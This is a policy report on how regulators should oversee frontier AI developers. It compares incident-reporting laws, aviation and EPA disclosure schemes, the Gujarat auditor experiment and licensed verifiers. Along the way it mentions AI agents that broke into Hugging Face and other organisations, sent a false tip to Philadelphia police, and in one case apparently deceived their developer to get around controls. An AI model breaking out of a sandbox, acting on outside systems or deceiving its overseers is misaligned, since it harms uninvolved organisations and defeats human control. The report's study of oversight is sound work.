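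The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other organisations happened just before those powers took effect.

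In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that its AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

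Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission had publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU.

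The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on sale, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to deal with dangers arising from their development. Nobody meant to test these agents on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as a real-world test. A company that takes this point to court would not necessarily be acting in bad faith.

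The Commission has escalated one step at a time, from voluntary documents to requests and perhaps to a formal case. The companies had a chance to respond before each new step. The American task force began by warning publicly that it would not tolerate delay, although it had not yet set a deadline.

### Whether to punish a company that reports itself

Companies may disclose less if they are investigated over their own reports. Anthropic's victims had not noticed the break-ins, which might well have stayed secret if the company had said nothing. Lawyers at other companies will have seen that the White House issued a rebuke within hours of a report describing minimal harm. They may also have noticed that an AI safety group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

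However, reporting an incident openly does not undo the harm it caused. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had agreed to take part in a test. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person. A regulator that forgave every incident a company reported would let the company test carelessly and leave other people to suffer the harm.

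Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, showed in 1994 how a regulator can encourage companies to report incidents and still largely preserve their reason to prevent them. Suppose a company thinks that if it hides an incident, it has a 10% chance of being caught and having to pay $50 million. Hiding then costs it $5 million on average. If the regulator fines it $4.9 million for an incident it reports, the company does slightly better by reporting. Each incident still costs it almost as much as before, so it has nearly the same reason to prevent one.

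This works only if the fine is the main cost of reporting. Subpoenas, lawsuits and bad headlines also cost money, and if they come to more than $5 million, the company will hide the incident even if there is no fine. The regulator would then have to raise the penalty for hiding or make discovery more likely, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows about the incident. Anthropic found its cases by voluntarily searching its records. Under a strict reporting rule, a company that fears what it will have to report could search less, so an overseer needs to require monitoring as well as reporting.

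There is little sign so far that either company has become less open. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access the day after the subpoenas, and OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in mid-November. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "engage constructively with the FTC". But both arrangements were probably under way before October, and any chilling effect would take longer to appear. It would also be hard to detect, because outsiders cannot tell how many reports went unwritten.

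### What California and New York require

The state laws that companies and safety groups fought over also contain reporting duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
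| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Ban on using a report to seek penalties** | None | None |

Under California's SB 53, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The office can pass them to other agencies, and the law does not stop the attorney general from using them. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety plan, and an honest incident report may reveal such a failure, though an incident is not in itself a violation. New York also gives companies no guarantee that the state won't use their reports against them.

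Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. A shorter deadline gives a company less time to polish its story but also less time to find out what happened, so its first report is more likely to contain mistakes that later look like deceit. The code of practice handles this better by asking for a quick initial report and fuller ones afterwards. Its deadline for the first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

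SB 53 would not have covered the false tip, because its "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, which might describe what OpenAI's agents did in July. Most of what the two companies disclosed in 2026 therefore went beyond what California required. Officials who want such reports to continue cannot rely on existing state laws to require them.

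### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots once had the same reason to keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started collecting reports of such mistakes in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends a report to NASA, whose analysts may phone the sender with questions. They then remove the names, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and add the rest to a public database.

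The sender gets two protections. The FAA may not use the report itself in an enforcement case. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspension as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
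- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached, so the protection is narrow and more useful for reports of warning signs than for reports of disasters.

People have filed more than two million reports, which suggests that they trust the arrangement, though some pilots probably file mainly for the protection. The number does not prove that the arrangement made flying safer. Reports are voluntary, so analysts cannot use them to work out how often a mistake happens.

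Under rules like these, Anthropic's false tip might have qualified, since nobody intended it and the company reported it nine days after finding out. The break-ins probably would not have, because they harmed real organisations. Such a system might be most useful in AI for cases like OpenAI's in late May, when staff saw something strange and the people who needed to know did not understand it. A researcher could have sent a short confidential report, and other developers might have checked their own sandboxes before July. Boeing employees who knew about an alarming simulator test had not told the FAA either.

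AI incident reports would be harder to keep anonymous, however. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an expert might guess which one a report described. The aviation scheme also protects individuals. A company has lawyers, shareholders and a financial interest in testing quickly, so it has a weaker claim to forgiveness than a tired pilot who misread a chart.

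### Discounts for companies that audit themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy in 1995, and revised it in 2000, that reduces fines for companies that find their own violations. An EPA fine usually has two parts, one to take away whatever the company saved by breaking the rule and one for the seriousness of the offence. If a company finds its violation through a regular audit and meets eight other conditions, the EPA waives the second part completely. If it finds the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions, the EPA waives 75% of that part. The EPA can still collect what the company saved, so a polluter does not end up better off than a competitor that paid to comply.

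The company has to disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before the government or someone else would probably have found it. It normally has to fix the problem within 60 days. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm and repeats of the same or a closely related violation at the same site within three years.

These conditions separate the 2026 cases fairly sensibly. Anthropic found the false tip by looking for problems, reported it within 21 days and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. But it had already reported several incidents in which Claude acted on real websites or systems, so a regulator would have to decide whether the tip counted as a repeat. OpenAI would have more trouble with the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Both companies could lose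 the discount for the break-ins if the regulator judged the harm serious.

Research on the policy partly supports both sides of the argument. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor, such as faulty paperwork, compared with those the EPA found itself. Reduced penalties for self-reporting may therefore produce many reports of minor violations while larger ones stay hidden.

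Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that companies that reported themselves went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators had also started to inspect these companies less, and the improvement suggests that this was justified. However, companies chose whether to report themselves, so those that did may already have been more conscientious.

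These findings count against the simple fear that investigations stop companies from reporting. At least in environmental regulation, enforcement and leniency together seem to encourage disclosure, perhaps because a company has little reason to confess to a regulator that never investigates. The FTC and the Commission could investigate and still reward candour by saying in advance how much credit a prompt and complete report earns. They could also treat the 72 days in Philadelphia as a failure of monitoring and judge Anthropic's honesty only by the nine days.

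## What the cases share, and how oversight designs compare

The three questions for telling a spiral from warranted distrust have different answers across the seven cases. The table's last two columns show whether a neutral party established the facts and whether there were signs of capture.

| Case | Was the act ambiguous? | Did suspicion follow the evidence? | Did the response make things worse? | Neutral fact-finder? | Signs of capture? |
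|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nursing homes** | Often, as many standards were vague | Unclear | Probably, when inspectors stigmatised | A second nurse, in 50 homes | Some, with little effect on enforcement |
| **Banks and Boeing** | Sometimes, but Boeing's deception was not | Too slowly | No, leniency did more harm | Only afterwards | Strong, but short of proof |
| **Pentagon and Anthropic** | Mostly | Hardly | Partly | Two courts, after the penalty | Few |
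| **OpenAI's board and staff** | Some acts were | Partly, but directors checked little | Yes, secrecy turned staff against the board | A law firm, after the firing | Possible, unproven |
| **METR and Anthropic** | Yes, especially the redactions | Yes | No, access grew | METR itself | Few |
| **State AI laws** | Nearly always | Rarely | Yes, after OpenAI's subpoenas | None | Alleged on all sides, unproven |
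| **Incident reports** | The delays were | Too early to tell | No sign yet | METR and Redwood, for one incident | None so far |

These disputes are well documented but not a random sample, so counting them proves little. Still, in most of them a neutral fact-finder came late or never. Judge Lin gave her final ruling almost six months after the Pentagon's designation, and WilmerHale finished its review nearly four months after Sam Altman's dismissal. METR was already inside Anthropic when it questioned the company's claims, and that disagreement stayed small. But a company that invites an evaluator in may have been easier to work with from the start.

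### Misreading, conflicts of interest and hostility

A misreading can end when someone supplies the missing fact. Anyone who knew how the Pentagon had installed Claude could have told Emil Michael that Anthropic could not switch it off during an operation.

Facts do much less to resolve a conflict of interest. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were on Boeing's payroll, and a better understanding between Boeing and the FAA would not have changed that. The remedy is to change who chooses these people, who pays them and who can punish them.

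Neither an explanation nor a better incentive scheme will stop someone who intends harm. If Lin was right that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, another meeting would not have helped, but a court could order the government to stop. Similarly, a regulator needs investigators and penalties when its source of information is lying to it.

A remedy can do damage if it addresses the wrong cause. Frequent friendly meetings clear up misreadings, but they also give regulatory capture time to develop. A rule that only a judge can block a model protects a company from a vengeful official, but it also slows down an honest official trying to block a dangerous model. Most disputes also have more than one cause. OpenAI's safety team may have misunderstood the promise of 20% of the company's computing power, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to give the team less. An overseer that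 cannot be sure of the cause should prefer designs that do little harm if its diagnosis is wrong.

### The Gujarat auditing experiment

The best evidence on any of these designs comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's pollution, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board.

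The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, and the board could disqualify any who filed false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

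Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try something different. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
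3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

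At these plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An invented number in that range would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

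The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the drop was not due to better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, where 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group exaggerate the difference, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

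The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because of how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 50% over the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

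Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot tell how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that tying pay to accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors might take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it, and checks would achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers.

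Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked if it had run longer.

The researchers did not measure hostility, but plant managers who know their auditor was chosen by lottery have little reason to take the choice as an accusation. The same is true of California's random safety inspections. The result on capture is much clearer. The same firms that had filed false reports became more honest when someone other than the plant chose and paid them and checked their work, so the improvement did not require a change in the auditors' character or outlook.

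### Sanctions in steps and hearings before penalties

There is less evidence for other designs. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter describe research on preventing capture as still at an early stage.

Graduated sanctions limit the damage when an overseer's suspicion is mistaken, as Scholz argued. The European Commission has proceeded step by step with OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the Pentagon went from a contract dispute almost straight to one of its harshest measures. But a graduated approach can also let an overseer that is too sympathetic to its industry issue warnings for years and justify the delay as patience.

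Another possible weakness is that companies may find the milder penalties in a range easy to ignore, as plants slightly over the pollution board's limit apparently did in Gujarat. Even a mild penalty has to be unpleasant enough that companies want to avoid it. An overseer can also announce in advance how many lapses lead to which penalty. A company is then less likely to take a penalty personally, and a captured official has to break a public rule to be lenient. The Australian nursing-home results are consistent with this approach but do not test it directly.

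A hearing before a penalty lets a company correct mistakes while the overseer can still change its mind without much embarrassment. Once Hegseth had publicly announced Anthropic's designation, withdrawing it would have been humiliating. Among the nursing homes, those whose directors felt they had had a say tended to improve more, though that evidence is uncertain.

Hearings are less useful against capture, and a rich company can use them to delay, but they do produce a record of why an overseer backed down. Courts offer another check. Moss and Carpenter cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill's argument that judges are harder to capture than regulators, partly because they have lifetime tenure. But courts act only after a decision, and only if someone with the right to sue does so. If a model could cause serious harm within days, the overseer should be able to block it first and hold the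 hearing soon afterwards.

### Separate offices and rotating staff

Aviation's confidential reporting system separates the people who receive reports from those who punish pilots, so a friendly relationship with the first group cannot win leniency from the second. The system's popularity does not show how much of its benefit comes from the separation. An AI version would also need a clear rule on which facts pass to the enforcers, or companies could report serious misconduct to keep it from them.

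Moss and Carpenter set out theories for and against splitting regulators in general. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue that colluding with regulators costs an industry more when two of them each hold part of the information. But Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, points out that in a highly complex industry even honest regulators lack expertise. Dividing them could spread what expertise they have more thinly and make each office more dependent on the industry. AI fits McCarty's description well, so two offices might do better to share a technical team.

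Rotation is also meant to prevent capture, but in Gujarat a three-year limit on using the same audit firm did not keep auditors honest. A new auditor had the same reason to please the plant as the old one. Rotation makes more sense when the problem is personal loyalty, as it may have been with some bank examiners. Rotation would be difficult in AI, because METR spent months learning how Anthropic works and few other organisations could take METR's place.

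Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For AI, a reasonable compromise might be a fixed term of perhaps three years, with a second evaluator repeating some of the work, much as state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks.

### Publication and outside groups

Because METR had the right to publish, outsiders had to guess less about its work at Anthropic. A right to publish also makes it harder for a captured evaluator to stay quiet, because people expect a report. But publicity can make a company defensive, as Helen Toner's paper did at OpenAI, so the evaluator should show the company its findings before publishing them, without giving the company a veto.

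Some evidence suggests that publicity changes what officials do. In research that Moss and Carpenter review, American lawmakers of the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns on an issue after investigative journalists had written about it. Mine safety regulators also became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Neither study examined evaluators' reports, which are usually less dramatic than news of a mining disaster.

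*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to examine when a regulator, which could be a private audit firm, will do its job properly. Careful work costs the regulator an amount *c*, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further *v*. In the basic version, users cannot tell careful regulators from careless ones, so a regulator always gains by being careless, no matter how severely careful regulators punish developers.

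A government could pay the regulator a reward *r* for each unsafe developer it catches. If everyone uses AI and a share *s* of developers is unsafe, careful work then earns the regulator this much more than careless work:

*s*(*r* − *v*) − *c*

Suppose *c* is 1, *v* is 0.5 and *r* is 4. Careful work then has an advantage of 0.75 when half the developers are unsafe, but a disadvantage of 0.3 when only a fifth are. The reward therefore weakens as it succeeds, because a careful regulator has fewer unsafe developers left to catch.

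In another version, users know each regulator's reputation and refuse to use AI that a careless one oversees. The regulator receives funding *b* only if people use the AI, so careful work now has an advantage of

*b* − *c* − *sv*

If *b* is 2, this comes to 1 even when every developer is safe. Alalawi and colleagues have shown this only in theory, and users could hardly judge a regulator's reputation unless they could see its work. But the model gives a good reason to publish evaluations in years when evaluators find nothing wrong.

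Tripartism, which gives outside groups the right to sue, protects better against capture but is more likely to create hostility. The evidence comes mainly from theory and case studies. In Daniel Schwarcz's work, as summarised by Moss and Carpenter, consumer groups seem to help most when they have a clear common purpose, public legitimacy and real expertise. Encode and The Midas Project have a purpose, but they lack access to the models. A cautious start would be to let qualified groups ask a court to review an overseer's decision not to act, but not sue companies for damages.

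### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also wanted audits in California and New York, but the provision was cut from both laws.

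The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has several protections against biased audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law. The audit report must explain any significant departures from the law's requirements and disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it.

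However, the developer still chooses the auditor and can pay it, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Even with payment by results banned, the auditor can still hope to be hired again next year. The law also does not provide for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

The audit covers whether a developer has followed the law's rules on safety planning and disclosure, including the rule that it follow its own safety plan. An auditor could therefore give good marks to a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan, much as the American nursing home set easy goals for its residents and met them.

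The developer may redact the report before publishing it, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, which addresses some of the guessing over METR's November report. But the state is entitled to see only the redacted version, so a regulator that suspected a developer of hiding something in the redactions would need another way to find out.

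Illinois law gives the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general the same incident reports, within 72 hours of the developer having reason to believe a serious incident occurred. The attorney general is also the only official who can sue for the law's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so Illinois does not separate receiving reports from punishing developers. The law does protect one kind of honest mistake, since a false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

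The agency must give a company notice and a hearing before fining it $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement. The attorney general has to go to court to seek the larger penalties. Members of the public can report incidents, but they cannot sue under the Act or force anyone to act on their reports.

### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for private verification of AI, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the government set safety standards and license competing private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

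Several states have taken up the idea. Fathom (2026) reported that Virginia ordered a study of such verifiers in April 2026. Fathom also announced that Connecticut's legislature had voted for a voluntary pilot programme. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that California's legislature has passed a bill that Fathom sponsored.

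The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require each very large developer to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safety measures continuously (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). PolicyRisk puts the thresholds for a very large developer at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if it lost that independence.

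Fathom argues that competition and the threat of losing a licence will keep verifiers honest. The record of Gujarat's auditors is a reason to doubt this. They also competed for work and could lose their certificates, but they competed partly on leniency, and the board did little to check their reports. The threat may be even weaker in AI, where a verifier could overlook a serious danger for years before anything went wrong. A government would have to look for bad work by having someone else repeat some of the verifiers' checks.

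| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What should keep the auditor honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, old rules** | The plant | Certificates and a three-year limit |
| **Gujarat, new rules** | A random draw | Central pay, repeat measurements and, later, rewards for accuracy |
| **Illinois** | The developer | Bans on financial interests and on payment by results |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The developer, among licensed verifiers | A licence that the government can revoke |
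| **Anthropic's draft bill** | The developer | The auditor's own certification |

The FRONTIER Act's licences are an improvement on self-certification because the government can at least remove a verifier from the licensed list. Lawmakers could go further by assigning each developer a verifier from that list and paying the verifier from a common fund. Illinois already charges large developers fees in proportion to their share of the cost of running its law, and it could collect audit fees in the same way.

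AI would be harder to audit than a textile plant. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, but two competent AI evaluators might disagree about what a test result means, as METR's two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. A second evaluator could still check facts, such as whether a test took place, what the model did and whether the report left out a bad result. Accuracy bonuses would be risky where there is no agreed right answer, because evaluators might copy whatever they expected the checker to say.

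There are also few qualified evaluators, and MultiState counts only roughly a year and a half between the Illinois law and its first audits for building up expertise. A rule that barred every evaluator with industry experience might leave almost nobody to do the work. Developers would object to showing valuable secrets to a stranger, so a government could let them reject a proposed evaluator for a stated conflict of interest or security problem, with someone other than the developer deciding whether the objection was fair.

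The FRONTIER Act separates reporting from punishment better than Illinois does, but not completely. Companies would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, while the federal attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could opt in both to receive the reports and to enforce the law, which would combine the two roles in those states. According to Fathom, an earlier draft of the bill would have required verifiers to notify attorneys general if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. Such a duty makes verifiers harder to capture, but a developer's staff may be less candid with a verifier who has to report every breach to a prosecutor.

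The bill went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Such rules would fill a gap, but they would not make the verifier who checks the sandboxes any more independent.

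### A late report under a combined design

The hypothetical developer whose update switched off a safety filter had three days to report the fault and took twelve. Under a combined design, the regulator would have assigned the developer an auditor before the fault occurred, for a fixed term and paid from a common fund. It would also have announced in advance that any developer's late report would lead to the same limited check of company messages.

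On day twelve, a reporting office receives the report, asks whether the filter is working again, and warns other developers about the fault without naming the company. The enforcement office cannot legally use the report as evidence, but it can still use the company's records.

On day thirteen, the auditor starts trying to establish when engineers found the fault and when anyone realised it was serious enough to report. By day twenty, the auditor gives the findings to the company and the enforcement office at the same time. The company then has a week to correct mistakes.

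If the messages show engineers arguing about what counted as serious, the enforcement office issues a warning and clarifies the rule. A second late report for the same reason would bring a small fine. If the messages show managers agreeing to keep quiet, the office opens a case, holds a hearing and seeks a large penalty. In either case, the auditor publishes a short account, including anything the company has redacted and the date it received the findings.

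The calculation from the beginning of the report can show what the auditor adds. After one late report, the careful official thought there was a 33% chance that the company was willing to deceive. Suppose the auditor would find signs of concealment at 80% of such companies, and would wrongly find them at 5% of honest ones. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.33 × 0.2) ÷ (0.33 × 0.2 + 0.67 × 0.95) = about 10%

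If the auditor does find signs of concealment, it rises to about 89%. Either way, the official has a much better basis for choosing between a warning and a penalty.

Now suppose the company had picked a lenient auditor who reports concealment at only 20% of deceitful companies. A clean result would lower the official's estimate only slightly, to about 30%. An honest company is therefore worse off choosing its own auditor, because people have little reason to believe a clean result.

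Other parts of the design protect against capture. A second evaluator repeats a random fifth of the auditor's checks, and a qualified safety group can ask a court to review a decision to drop the case. The arrangement would still fail if the managers had agreed in person to keep quiet and had written nothing down. The regulator would then depend on an employee willing to report them, and therefore on whistleblower protection.

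### A company that intends to evade

A sceptic could object that these precautions are wasted on a company that has already decided to evade the rules. A warning gives it time to hide evidence, advance notice of how checks work lets it prepare for them, and a hearing reveals how much the regulator knows. Some firms do set out to evade the rules. In Gujarat, auditors and many plants cheated for years under a system that relied on their honesty.

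The objection holds for goodwill on its own. In the experiment that gives the strongest support for any design compared here, the regulator did not have to trust the plants or the auditors. A new overseer with little money should therefore pay for independent checks before workshops and liaison officers.

An overseer seldom knows in advance which companies intend to evade. If one in five does, treating them all as cheats antagonises four honest companies for each dishonest one. Under the combined design, an evader gains little from a polite start, because the auditor begins work the next day regardless. The regulator therefore loses almost nothing by being polite to an evader, as long as the checks do not depend on politeness.

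A firm determined to evade oversight may also try to skip the checks. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were among them. A voluntary scheme like the one Fathom describes would let a careless AI developer skip the checks without breaking any rule.

The objection is strongest where one evasion could cause a catastrophe. A plant that cheats for a season can clean up the next year, and the regulator can learn from its mistake, but if an AI developer hides a dangerous fault, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. How gently an overseer begins should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do as well as on how honest the company seems. The regulator can begin with a routine check if a report about a broken filter is late, but if a model's fault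 could help someone make a biological weapon, it should restrict access to the model that day and investigate the company's motives afterwards.
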